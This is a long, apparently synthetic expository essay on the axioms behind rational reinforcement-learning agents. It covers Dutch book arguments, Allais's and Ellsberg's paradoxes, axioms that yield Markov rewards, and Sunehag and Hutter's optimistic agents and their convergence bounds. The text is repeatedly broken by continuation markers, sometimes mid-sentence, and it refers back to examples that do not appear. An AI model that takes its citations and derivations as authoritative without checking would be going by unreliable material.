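Suppose an agent considers three outcomes equally likely and values each reward at the signed square root of its size. A gain of 4 then counts as 2, and a loss of 4 as −2. The agent accepts a bet if its three values sum to at least zero. The bet $(1, 1, -4)$ has the values 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero, so the agent is willing to take it. The same goes for $(1, -4, 1)$ and $(-4, 1, 1)$. But

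$$(1, 1, -4) + (1, -4, 1) + (-4, 1, 1) = (-2, -2, -2),$$

so an agent that takes all three loses 2 for certain. This doesn't depend on ties. If we replace each 4 with 3.9, every bet has a slightly positive value, and the three together still lose 1.9.

The agent satisfies the other axioms. Reversing the signs of a bet reverses the sign of its total value, so the agent will always take at least one side, and it accepts every sure profit. It violates only the addition part of the combination axiom. It satisfies the scaling part, since doubling a bet multiplies all its values by $\sqrt{2}$.

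The agent's betting odds have the same fault. It will pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 on a single outcome, because at that price a gain of 0.80 on one outcome balances a loss of 0.20 on the other two. It will pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 on either of two outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general method for exploiting such prices. A bookmaker sells the agent the ticket on two outcomes for 0.80 and buys a ticket on each of them from the agent for 0.20. Each trade is fair at the agent's own prices, but the payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.40.

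### Must the agent take all the bets?

The agent would refuse $(-2, -2, -2)$ as a single bet. It loses only if being willing to take each of the three bets makes it willing to take all three together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states this as a separate premise, the *package principle*: if an agent ought to pay $X$ for one bet and $Y$ for another, it ought to pay $X + Y$ for both.

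Frederic Schick challenged that premise in 1986. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, sets out the objection before replying to it. If $p$ and $q$ can't both be true, a ticket on $p$ and a ticket on $q$ together pay exactly what a single ticket on "$p$ or $q$" pays. An agent that priced the pair differently from the single ticket would be valuing the same thing in two ways, which Ramsey called absurd. But an agent can avoid this inconsistency without pricing the pair at the sum of the two separate prices. It could price the tickets on $p$ and $q$ at 0.20 each, and price both the pair and the "$p$ or $q$" ticket at 0.80. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* adds that if the agent cares about the net result of all its transactions, it isn't clear why it ought to make all three of the transactions needed to exploit it.

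Armendt gives a case in which bets interfere with each other. Someone has \$2. The bus costs \$1 and a cab, which they would prefer, costs \$6. They would risk \$1 to win \$6 if a die shows a six, since they can still take the bus if they lose. On its own, the same bet on a five would also be acceptable to them. But they won't take both bets, because losing both means walking home.

Suppose walking is worth 0, the bus 6 and the cab 10. Either bet alone gains 4 on its winning face and loses nothing on the others. Adding these two lists of values gives a gain of 4 on a five or a six and no loss anywhere, which anyone should accept. But actually taking both bets loses 6 on each of the other four faces. The example therefore doesn't violate combination, as long as the entries in a bet measure value instead of dollars. It does undermine one defence of the axiom, that two acceptable bets should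 be acceptable together, because taking two bets together may not produce the sum of their lists.

Armendt replies that most doubts about adding bets are doubts about scaling them. Someone who gives extra weight to compounded losses should already object to doubling the stakes of a single bet. The Dutch book argument assumes that degrees of belief don't vary with the stakes, so this person rejects its whole conception of belief rather than exposing a gap in its reasoning. Armendt also allows a weaker assumption, that an agent's odds stay fixed only within a suitable range of stakes. Sunehag and Hutter's axiom sets no such range, since it permits multiplication by any positive number.

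This reply doesn't apply to the square-root agent, whose odds are the same at all stakes but whose price for a combination of bets differs from the total price of its parts. Armendt's argument covers agents that pay less for a combination than for its parts, and he concedes that it doesn't cover agents that pay more. His only example of paying more is a person who overpays for a broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones, and he doubts that such cases are common enough to matter. The square-root agent also pays more, since it pays 0.80 for a combination whose parts it would buy for 0.40.

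When the agent is choosing a policy, we can avoid the question of packages altogether, because it ends up with only one policy. Consider four policies and three equally likely environments:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.90 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5.47 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |

Switching from A to B is the bet $(-4, 1, 1)$, from B to C it is $(1, -4, 1)$, and from C to D it is $(1, 1, -4)$. If the agent judges each switch by the signed square roots of the differences, it is willing to make all three and ends up with a guaranteed 3 instead of a guaranteed 5. It never holds two bets at once, so rejecting the package principle doesn't prevent this loss.

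The agent can avoid this loss by taking the square roots of each policy's own values, as in the last column. It then ranks the policies in the order A, B, C, D and stays with A. But it no longer compares policies by treating their difference as a bet, which is how Sunehag and Hutter define preference. It is risk-averse, and a sure-loss argument gives it no reason to change.

### Risk aversion and Allais's choices

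This risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed 4 to an even chance of 9 or 0, because $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and the gamble is worth only 1.5. Suppose it receives an extra 100 whatever it does. The guaranteed option is then worth $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{109} + \sqrt{100}) \approx 10.22$, so the agent switches to the gamble. The difference between the options hasn't changed, so Sunehag and Hutter's definition rules out the switch. Yet it seems reasonable for an agent that has 100 to worry less about losing 4.

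The usual way to accommodate such an agent is to replace the rewards with utilities. If we record the square roots themselves, the agent maximizes an ordinary average. There are well-known choices for which this doesn't work, published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and receives a prize in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
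|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them millionaires for certain, but prefer D to C because both probably pay nothing and D's prize is much larger. A − B and C − D both equal $(1, -4, 0)$, so an agent that judges options by their difference must choose A and C, or B and D, unless it is indifferent.

No utility function $u$ for money can explain the common pattern of choosing A over B and D over C. Preferring A to B requires $11u(1) > 10u(5) + u(0)$, while preferring D to C requires the opposite inequality. The diminishing value of additional money therefore cannot fully explain these choices, as it does the square-root agent's.

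*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an argument for von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom that also applies here. Suppose someone has drawn the ticket but hasn't looked at it. If it is one of tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is one of the first eleven, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. So only the first eleven tickets should affect either choice.

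A person who chooses A and D can answer that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. If that regret matters to them, B's first entry is lower than D's, and the inequalities no longer conflict. But the value of an outcome then depends on what the person gave up as well as what they received. A learning agent's reward function could account for this only if it depended on earlier history as well as the latest payment.

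Sunehag and Hutter cite Allais's paper as evidence that expected utility theory describes human behaviour poorly, and consider the theory more suitable as a norm or a design principle for artificial agents. A designer can build an agent that doesn't choose as people do. But if the agent is meant to act for someone who chooses A and D, the designer must either override one of those choices or include the regret in the reward.

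### The price of treating reward as utility

A defender of the axioms can answer all these objections by saying that reward is utility by definition. The first agent's three bets, measured in the agent's own square-root values, are $(1, 1, -2)$, $(1, -2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1, 1)$, which sum to the zero bet. In these units the agent satisfies all four axioms, with a weight of one third on each outcome.

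This reply makes it harder to explain why we should add the lists. An agent that takes all three of the original bets still loses 2, which it values at $-\sqrt{2}$, even though the three utilities sum to zero. The axiom is now about adding utilities, and taking two bets does not in general give an agent the sum of their utility lists. The axiom therefore needs other support, most naturally from an argument for maximizing expected utility, such as the one about the unseen ticket.

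The reply also requires someone to choose the right reward numbers. A designer who would rather have a robot collect 4 grams of dust for certain than have an even chance of 9 grams or none can't use grams as the reward, because the gamble averages 4.5 grams. Suppose the designer values the total dust at its square root. Rewarding each step with the square root of that step's dust would still be wrong, because four steps that collect 1 gram each would get a total reward of 4 instead of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The first gram should add 1 and the fourth only $\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{3} \approx 0.27$, so the reward for collecting a gram must depend on how much the robot has already collected.

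### Axioms that produce a reward

Several papers examine when preferences determine the kind of reward used in reinforcement learning. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start with goals, which they represent as preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any particular environment. They contrast this with the work of Sunehag and Hutter, who start with an environment and a reward function and characterize rational agents.

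If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. We can then define the reward for the next transition $t$ (an observation and an action) as the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

Such rewards always add up to the right total, but they may depend on the entire history, as in the dust example. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute them.

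They therefore look for conditions under which the reward depends only on the latest transition, which makes it a *Markov reward*. Their extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same transition comes before two different futures $A$ and $B$. In terms of utilities, it says that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$. We can express this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, for example, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of $t \cdot A$ or $B$ and an even chance of $t \cdot B$ or $A$. Both lotteries include the same two futures and the same transition, and they differ only in which future has to wait.

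To see why this gives a reward, let $B$ be the empty history, with utility zero, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ on its own. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the usual formula for discounted reward, except that the discount may vary from one transition to another. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when such a representation exists. The discounts are those for which the axiom holds, and the rewards are unique except for a positive scale factor.

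The designer who values the square root of total dust satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Let $t$ be a transition that collects 1 gram. Without $t$, a future that collects 3 grams is better than one that collects none by $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. After $t$, the advantage is $\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{1} = 1$, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be about 0.58. For a future that collects 8 grams, the advantages are 2.83 and 2, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be about 0.71, and no single discount fits both cases. Adding the running total to the reward function's input fixes this.

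Some goals fail earlier, because they violate independence. Suppose a robot must collect as much dust as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. In this example, simplified from Bowling and colleagues, reckless cleaning collects 1 unit of dust with a safety score of −1, and careful cleaning collects none with a score of 1. Let $A$ be an even chance of reckless or careful cleaning, and let $B$ be reckless cleaning for certain. The robot prefers $A$, because the expected safety score of $B$ is below zero. Now mix each option equally with careful cleaning. The mixture with $A$ yields an expected 0.25 units of dust and a score of 0.5, and the mixture with $B$ yields 0.5 units and a score of 0. Both meet the safety requirement, so the robot prefers the mixture with $B$, which collects more dust. Independence rules out this reversal, so no utility function on histories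 can represent the goal, even one that depends on the whole history.

Penalties for risk can cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Its objective is its average total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. They attribute the difficulty to temporal γ-indifference and suggest letting the reward depend on more of the past. This can produce the right behaviour in their example, but a general dislike of variance also violates independence. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0, but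 prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 2 or 0.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give separate requirements for two simpler kinds of reward. They add a memorylessness axiom, which says that an agent comparing two futures from its present state can ignore how it got there. Each transition then has a reward and a positive number that multiplies everything afterwards. For example, damaging a motor might carry no immediate penalty but halve all later utility. The plain sum of rewards that the cleaning robot used over its ten steps requires a stronger axiom, which makes every multiplier 1. They call this axiom additivity, although it concerns successive parts of a history, not bets.

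A constant discount below 1 is also a special case. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a discount that can depend on the state and action and can sometimes exceed 1, provided that later rewards are discounted in the long run. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down but not climb up. If we fix the discount and choose rewards to match the utilities of the high path and of four routes that involve jumping down, those rewards imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order.

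Pitis shows that a decision process with a fixed discount can still give the correct utility for the best policy, although its utilities for other policies may be wrong. That is enough for an agent that knows its environment, but it may not be enough for one that averages over environments, because the policy with the highest average may not be best in any of them, as with the cleaning robot's policy Look.

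Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. If two actions are each worth 1, an agent that chooses between them at random may value its position at $1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$, although a coin toss between the same two results would be worth only 1. This violates the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) therefore applies independence only to randomness in the environment. For the agent's own choices, Pitis uses other axioms, which imply this kind of bonus. One of them ties the probability of choosing an action to the value lost by removing it, and he calls this a strong assumption.

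He considers including the bonus a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. His distinction is not an objection to averaging over environments, since the agent doesn't choose which environment is real.

### One scale for all environments

Even when preferences determine a reward function, the size of any one reward means little. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. For example, doubling all rewards in every environment changes no choices. But if the units differ between environments, we can no longer read the agent's weights as its beliefs.

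Suppose the best possible reward is 10 in one environment and 1 in another, and an agent puts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on raw reward in the two environments. Converting these to weights on fractions of the best possible reward, as described earlier, gives 2 and 0.8, or about 0.71 and 0.29 when scaled to sum to one.

Under one description, the agent considers the first environment a quarter as likely as the second, and under the other, about two and a half times as likely. Suppose one option earns 10 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while another earns nothing in the first and 1 in the second. The agent chooses the first option under either description. The expected rewards are 2 and 0.8 under the first description, and 0.71 and 0.29 under the second, which counts the reward of 10 as 1.

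We also can't tell which description is right by watching the agent learn. If an observation is three times as likely in the first environment as in the second, Bayes' rule triples the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's in both descriptions. The two descriptions therefore still imply the same choices, as long as the units stay fixed.

Sunehag and Hutter nevertheless say in the 2011 paper that the two criteria diverge once the agent updates its beliefs. They don't explain why, but their updated rule divides a policy's remaining reward by the best *remaining* reward, which can change during the run. They use this ratio to measure skill late in a run, when little reward is left under any policy.

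Adding a coin toss to the example shows the effect. The coin is fair in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from the toss about which one is real. In the first environment, the best remaining reward is 18 after heads and 2 after tails, which averages 10. In the second, it is 1 either way. After the toss, the agent presses either a left button, which earns the best remaining reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, or a right button, which does the reverse.

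After tails, left is worth $0.2 \cdot 2 = 0.4$ in raw reward and right is worth 0.8, so the agent presses right. If we divide by the original best values of 10 and 1, right still scores higher, 0.29 to 0.14. If we divide by the new best values of 2 and 1, left scores higher, 0.71 to 0.29. Under both criteria, the plan before the toss was to press right after tails. An agent that keeps recalculating the best achievable reward therefore abandons its plan, even though it has learned nothing about the environment.

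Economists and statisticians study the question of units under the name *state-dependent utility*. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the "unique" probabilities in theorems like Savage's depend on which prizes we assume to be equally valuable in every state. In a simple version of their two-currency example, a dollar is worth 100 yen in one state and 200 in the other, and an agent ranks bets by the plain average of their dollar payoffs. If we treat a dollar as equally valuable in both states, the agent's probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. If we treat a yen as equally valuable in both, the same choices give 2/3 and 1/3, because a yen buys twice as many dollars in the first state.

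Sunehag and Hutter avoid this problem by fixing the unit in advance. Edi Karni, and later Schervish and colleagues, proposed determining it from preferences between hypothetical lotteries that select both the state and the prize with known probabilities. In our example, we could tell the designer that each environment has an even chance of being selected, then offer a choice between earning 10 in the first and nothing in the second, or nothing in the first and 1 in the second. The designer's opinion about which environment is real doesn't affect the answer, because the question stipulates the probabilities.

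The preferences in Bowling and colleagues' paper can serve the same purpose, since they compare histories from all environments through lotteries with known probabilities. A designer could first use them to fix the rewards, then use bets on the environment to find the weights. This works only if the history contains everything the designer cares about. If the designer values identical histories differently depending on which environment produced them, the reward can't reflect that difference, and it shows up in the weights instead.

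## Completeness and symmetry: agents with several priors

The strict axioms require an agent to have an answer for every list of rewards, including lists it will never face. Sunehag and Hutter concede, with their pizza example, that an agent with only one task can manage with qualitative beliefs. The cleaning robot is in this position if it only ever chooses between Stay and Look. Switching to Look raises its expected reward whenever the dusty landing has a probability above one ninth. The robot therefore only needs to believe that the dusty landing is the most likely of the three houses, since its probability is then at least one third.

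### Bets on which the agent has no opinion

Suppose we drop completeness and keep the other three axioms. The acceptable bets still form a convex cone, but it may now fill less than half of the space. Any closed convex cone is the overlap of the half-spaces that contain it, and here each half-space corresponds to one list of probabilities, because the cone contains every sure profit. So we get a set $P$ of lists instead of a single list $p$. Ties aside, the agent accepts a bet if its expected value is positive under every list in $P$ and rejects it if its expected value is negative under every list. If the expected value is positive under some lists and negative under others, the agent has no opinion.

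Suppose there are two outcomes, and let $P$ run from $(0.3, 0.7)$ to $(0.7, 0.3)$. A bet's value under any list in between lies between its values at the two ends, so we only need to check the ends. The bet $(1, -1)$ is worth −0.4 at one end and 0.4 at the other, so the agent has no opinion on it. The agent is not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would accept the bet if we added any positive amount to both entries. Adding 0.1 gives $(1.1, -0.9)$, which is still worth −0.3 at one end and 0.5 at the other, so the agent still has no opinion.

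The set also implies separate buying and selling prices. For a ticket that pays 100 on the first outcome, the agent will pay anything up to 30, and it will sell the ticket for anything above 70. Between 30 and 70, it is not committed to buying or selling. Isaac Levi named a closed convex set of this kind a *credal set*, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*).

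An agent that cannot rank two policies must still choose one. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that it should keep its current policy unless a switch raises expected reward under every list in $P$. An agent with a policy worth $(5, 5)$ then declines both the switch $(2, -1)$ and the switch $(-1, 2)$, because each is worth −0.1 under one of the lists, although the two together would gain 1 for certain. But it never ends up worse off for certain than when it started. An agent that settled such cases arbitrarily might switch from $(5, 5)$ to $(6, 3)$ and then to $(4, 4)$, losing 1 for certain, since each switch raises expected reward under one list and lowers it under another.

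### Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case rule

The best-known case for using several priors is Daniel Ellsberg's, published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Each ticket is for one urn and one colour, and pays 100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer a ticket on the first urn to one on the second.

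No single prior explains this. As Kosoy (2025) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a person who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn must give red a probability of 50 percent there, the same as in the first urn. All four tickets should then be equally good.

We can also express the conflict as a failure of the combination axiom. Suppose the person would pay a fee of 1 to exchange a ticket on red from the second urn for a ticket on red from the first, and the same fee to exchange a ticket on black from the second urn for another ticket on red from the first. Together, the two exchanges gain 98 if the first urn yields red and lose 102 if it yields black, whatever is drawn from the second. A person who knows that the first urn is evenly split should not want that bet.

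In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for an agent that makes Ellsberg's choices. Their agent values an option $f$ at

$$J(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_i p_i\, u(f_i),$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a closed convex set of probability assignments. (They write an integral, which also covers infinitely many states.) If $C$ allows the chance of red in the second urn to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility equals money, each ticket on that urn is worth 30 and each ticket on the first urn is worth 50.

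Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, but weaken von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The full axiom requires that mixing two options with any third option preserve their order. *Certainty-independence* requires this only when the third option has the same result in every state. Such an option can't protect against anything, so mixing it in shouldn't affect the order. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, which means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the axioms determine the set of priors $C$ uniquely.

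Mixing can help with the second urn. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the ticket on red and the ticket on black, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50 even though each ticket alone is worth 30. Howard Raiffa used this coin toss in 1961 to argue against Ellsberg's choices, since anyone can use it to turn a ticket on the unknown urn into an even bet. But once the coin has landed, the agent again holds a ticket worth 30 and may want to back out of the plan. The same difficulty arises when the agent updates its weights.

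The worst-case rule also conflicts with Sunehag and Hutter's way of comparing options, which would treat exchanging a ticket on red from the second urn for one from the first as a bet. If the chance of red in the second urn is $q$, this bet is worth $50 - 100q$, which is negative for $q$ above one half. A cautious agent that applies the worst-case rule to the exchange itself therefore declines it, and also declines the reverse exchange. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent compares the worst case of each ticket separately, so it prefers the ticket from the first urn and makes the exchange.

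### The axioms for a rational optimist

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter keep completeness and weaken symmetry instead. They describe their axioms as analogous to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, except that the rewards are given in advance and the agent is optimistic. A decision maker $(Z, \tilde{Z})$ is a rational optimist if it meets four conditions:

- *Disjoint completeness.* The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never both.
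- *Optimism.* If the agent rejects $x$, it does not reject $-x$.
- *Combination of rejected bets.* If the agent rejects $x$ and $y$, it rejects $\lambda x + \gamma y$ for all positive $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.
- *Sure loss.* The agent rejects every bet whose entries are all negative.

An agent that rejects one side of a bet must still accept the other. But an agent that accepts one side no longer has to reject the other, so it may accept both. The combination axiom now applies to rejected bets instead of accepted ones.

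The theorem says that for every rational optimist there is a set $P$ of probability assignments such that

$$\Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i > 0 \text{ for some } p \in P\Big\} \subseteq Z \subseteq \Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i \ge 0 \text{ for some } p \in P\Big\}.$$

One favourable assignment is thus enough for the agent to accept a bet.

The proof applies the cone argument to the rejected bets, which form a convex cone containing every sure loss. The optimism axiom ensures that the cone isn't the whole space. Its closure is the intersection of half-spaces of the form $\sum p_i x_i \le 0$ with non-negative coefficients, and scaling these coefficients to sum to one gives the members of $P$. A bet with positive value under some $p$ in $P$ lies outside the cone, so the agent must accept it, while a bet with negative value under every $p$ lies inside the cone, so the agent rejects it.

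Sunehag and Hutter add that $P$ never needs more members than there are outcomes. The theorem doesn't depend on this remark, which is true for two outcomes, where $P$ is an interval with two ends, but not for three. Suppose $P$ contains the assignments $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$, $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. Their first two entries, plotted as points, are the corners of a square, and removing any corner would change which bets an optimist accepts. For example, the bet $(3, 3, -7)$ is worth 1 under the last assignment, −1 under the middle two and −3 under the first, so an optimist accepts it only because of the last. Similar bets exist for the other three corners.

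Sunehag and Hutter obtain a *rational pessimist* by swapping the roles of $Z$ and $\tilde{Z}$, and "for some" in the theorem becomes "for every". If we swapped only the sets, the last axiom would require the agent to accept sure losses, so we also have to change "negative" to "positive" there.

For a given $P$, the optimist, the pessimist and the agent with incomplete preferences agree on every bet for which all the priors in $P$ rank accepting and rejecting the same way. On other bets, the optimist accepts, the pessimist rejects and the third agent does not rank the two options. If $P$ has a single member, all three choose using the same probabilities and disagree only on ties.

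To choose among several options, the optimist picks the one with the highest value under any assignment:

$$\arg\max_j \max_{p \in P} \sum_i p_i x^j_i.$$

If option $x$ wins because of its value under assignment $p$, that value is at least as high as the value of any other option $y$ under any assignment, including $p$. So $x - y$ has a value of at least zero under $p$, and switching from $y$ to $x$ is acceptable, at least as a tie. Switching back may also be acceptable, so the optimist needs the formula to make a choice.

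### Two accepted bets that lose together

If the optimist has the two assignments $(0.3, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, 0.3)$, it accepts the bet $(1, -2)$, because the bet's expected value under the second assignment is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. It also accepts $(-2, 1)$, because that bet's expected value under the first assignment is 0.1. The two bets add up to $(-1, -1)$, which loses 1 for certain.

Sunehag and Hutter reply that their axioms concern sequential decisions, in which the agent doesn't accept several bets at once. The timing does matter. Suppose the agent accepts $(1, -2)$ and learns the outcome before anyone offers it $(-2, 1)$ on the same outcome. If it has won 1, it knows that the second bet would lose 2 and refuses it. If it has lost 2, it takes the second bet and recovers 1. It ends with either 1 or −1, so it has no sure loss. If it must answer both offers before learning the outcome, it still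 loses 1 whatever the outcome.

The choice rule avoids a related trap. An optimist that judged each switch separately would move from $(5, 5)$ to $(6, 3)$ and then to $(4, 4)$, because the switches are the two bets above. Under the choice rule, it compares the policies' own best values, which are 5, 5.1 and 4, so it stops at $(6, 3)$.

Sunehag and Hutter also argue that accepting a bet may be the only way to see its outcome. A weather forecaster learns whether it rained regardless of the forecast, but an agent that never tries an action learns nothing about that action's effects. What the agent learns early can increase its later reward, so it has a reason to accept bets that look slightly unfavourable.

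This is a good reason for exploring, but it doesn't require several priors. Suppose the agent can play a machine for up to ten rounds. The machine either always pays 1 or always takes 2, and the agent can find out which only by playing. An agent that assigns probability 0.3 to the machine always paying values a single round at $0.3 - 1.4 = -1.1$. But the plan of playing once, and continuing only if the machine pays, is worth $0.3 \cdot 10 - 0.7 \cdot 2 = 1.6$. A strictly rational agent that plans all ten rounds therefore plays the machine, for the same reason the landowner bought the oil survey.

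The argument for optimism is stronger when the agent can't plan that far. If the agent looks only four rounds ahead, the same plan is worth $1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2$, and the agent never plays. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards up to about 100,000 steps away still matter, but the program searches only to the end of the current game, so its designers added random exploratory moves. An optimistic agent explores without them, because the best assignment makes the untried option look good even over a short horizon.

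However, optimism is a crude substitute for the missing part of the horizon. An optimist that gives the good machine a chance of either 0.3 or 0.7 values a single round at $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$ under the higher prior. It would therefore try the machine for the first time even in the tenth and last round, when it can no longer use what it learns.

Optimism differs from curiosity, which here means exploring whatever is most uncertain. Sunehag and Hutter compare an option whose return lies between 0 and 0.3 with one whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8. A curious algorithm picks the first, although its best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimist never makes such a choice. However, it would choose a third option, with a return between 0.2 and 0.85, over both, even though an agent with uniform beliefs would value that option at 0.525 and the second at 0.75.

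### What optimism guarantees

Sunehag and Hutter's main argument for the weaker axioms is that optimistic agents have guarantees that strictly rational agents can lack. Let $\mu$ be the real environment and $\xi$ the agent's mixture environment. Their Theorem 19, which concerns a single prior, assumes first that $\xi$ *dominates* $\mu$, meaning that $\xi$ gives every history at least $c$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, for some fixed $c > 0$. Any mixture that includes $\mu$ with positive weight does this. The theorem also assumes that $\xi$ is optimistic, meaning that from some time on, the best value achievable in $\xi$ is at least the best value achievable in $\mu$. Then, with probability one, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value converges to zero.

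By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, dominance makes the agent's predictions about its own policy $\pi$ converge to the truth. Late enough in the run, therefore,

$$V^\pi_\mu \;\ge\; V^\pi_\xi - \varepsilon \;=\; V^*_\xi - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V^*_\mu - \varepsilon.$$

The equality holds because $\pi$ is the best policy in $\xi$, and the last step uses optimism. Without optimism, the agent still learns what its own policy earns, but it may never find out that another policy would earn more. Meulemans and colleagues note that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour.

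Theorem 21 replaces the single mixture with a finite set of mixtures. Each must dominate the true environment, but only one needs to be optimistic at any late time, and which one can change over time. The optimism condition holds automatically if the true environment is in the set. A designer who can't decide which programming language should define AIXI's prior can include the priors from several languages.

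With a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent can be very simple. Among the environments consistent with its history, it picks the one where the best policy would earn the most reward. It follows that policy and picks again when an observation contradicts the chosen environment. If no observation ever does, the agent earns the reward it expected, which is at least as much as it could have earned in the true environment.

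Theorem 29 bounds the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of $|M|$ environments, there are at most

$$(|M| - 1)\,\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

such steps. With 10 environments, a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this is $9 \times 46.05$, or about 415. The factor of 9 is the largest possible number of contradictions, since nothing contradicts the true environment. The factor of 46 covers the steps before each contradiction, because a false promise matters only if it fails soon enough for discounting not to hide it. In the conference version, Sunehag and Hutter, in *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal*, used all 10 environments, which gives about 461.

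The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, which is a problem for large classes. Ten unknown features, each fixed at 0 or 1, make 1,024 environments and a bound of about 47,000 steps. Sunehag and Hutter improve on this by building environments from *laws*, each of which predicts only part of an observation. In this example 20 laws are enough, one for each value of each feature. An observation that contradicts a law eliminates every environment built from it, and the bound falls to about 920 steps.

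In a stochastic environment, an observation may be unlikely without being impossible. The agent therefore discards an environment once the history's probability under it falls below a fraction $z$ of the history's highest probability under any environment. The guarantee of eventual near-optimality now holds with probability at least $1 - z(|M| - 1)$, which is 0.91 for 10 environments and $z = 0.01$.

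All these results compare the agent with the best it could do *from its present position*, which can be a weak standard. As an optimist, the cleaning robot chooses Try and falls down the stairwell in the third house. From then on every policy earns nothing, so the robot's policy counts as optimal for the rest of the run. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge the problem and suggest letting a pessimist first rule out any action that leads to disaster in some environment. This would remove Try, and an optimist choosing between the other two policies would pick Look.

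### A walk along a line

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the need for optimism with six states in a row. The agent starts in the first state and can move left or right, but a move past either end leaves it where it is. The first state has a reward of 0, and the next four have a reward of −1. The last state has a reward of +1 in the good environment and −1 in the bad one. Suppose the agent receives a state's reward each time it enters or stays in that state.

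In the good environment, walking to the end and staying there is worth

$$-(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3) + \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^4 - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is positive when $\gamma^4$ is above one half, so an agent that knew it was in the good environment would walk at any discount factor above about 0.84.

In the bad environment, the agent discovers its mistake on reaching the end and walks back. It receives −1 nine times, five on the way out and four on the way back, for a total of $-(1-\gamma^9)/(1-\gamma)$. With equal weights on the two environments, exploring pays only if

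$$2\gamma^4 + \gamma^9 > 2,$$

which requires a discount above about 0.93. At a discount of 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Good environment | Bad environment | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explore | 3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |

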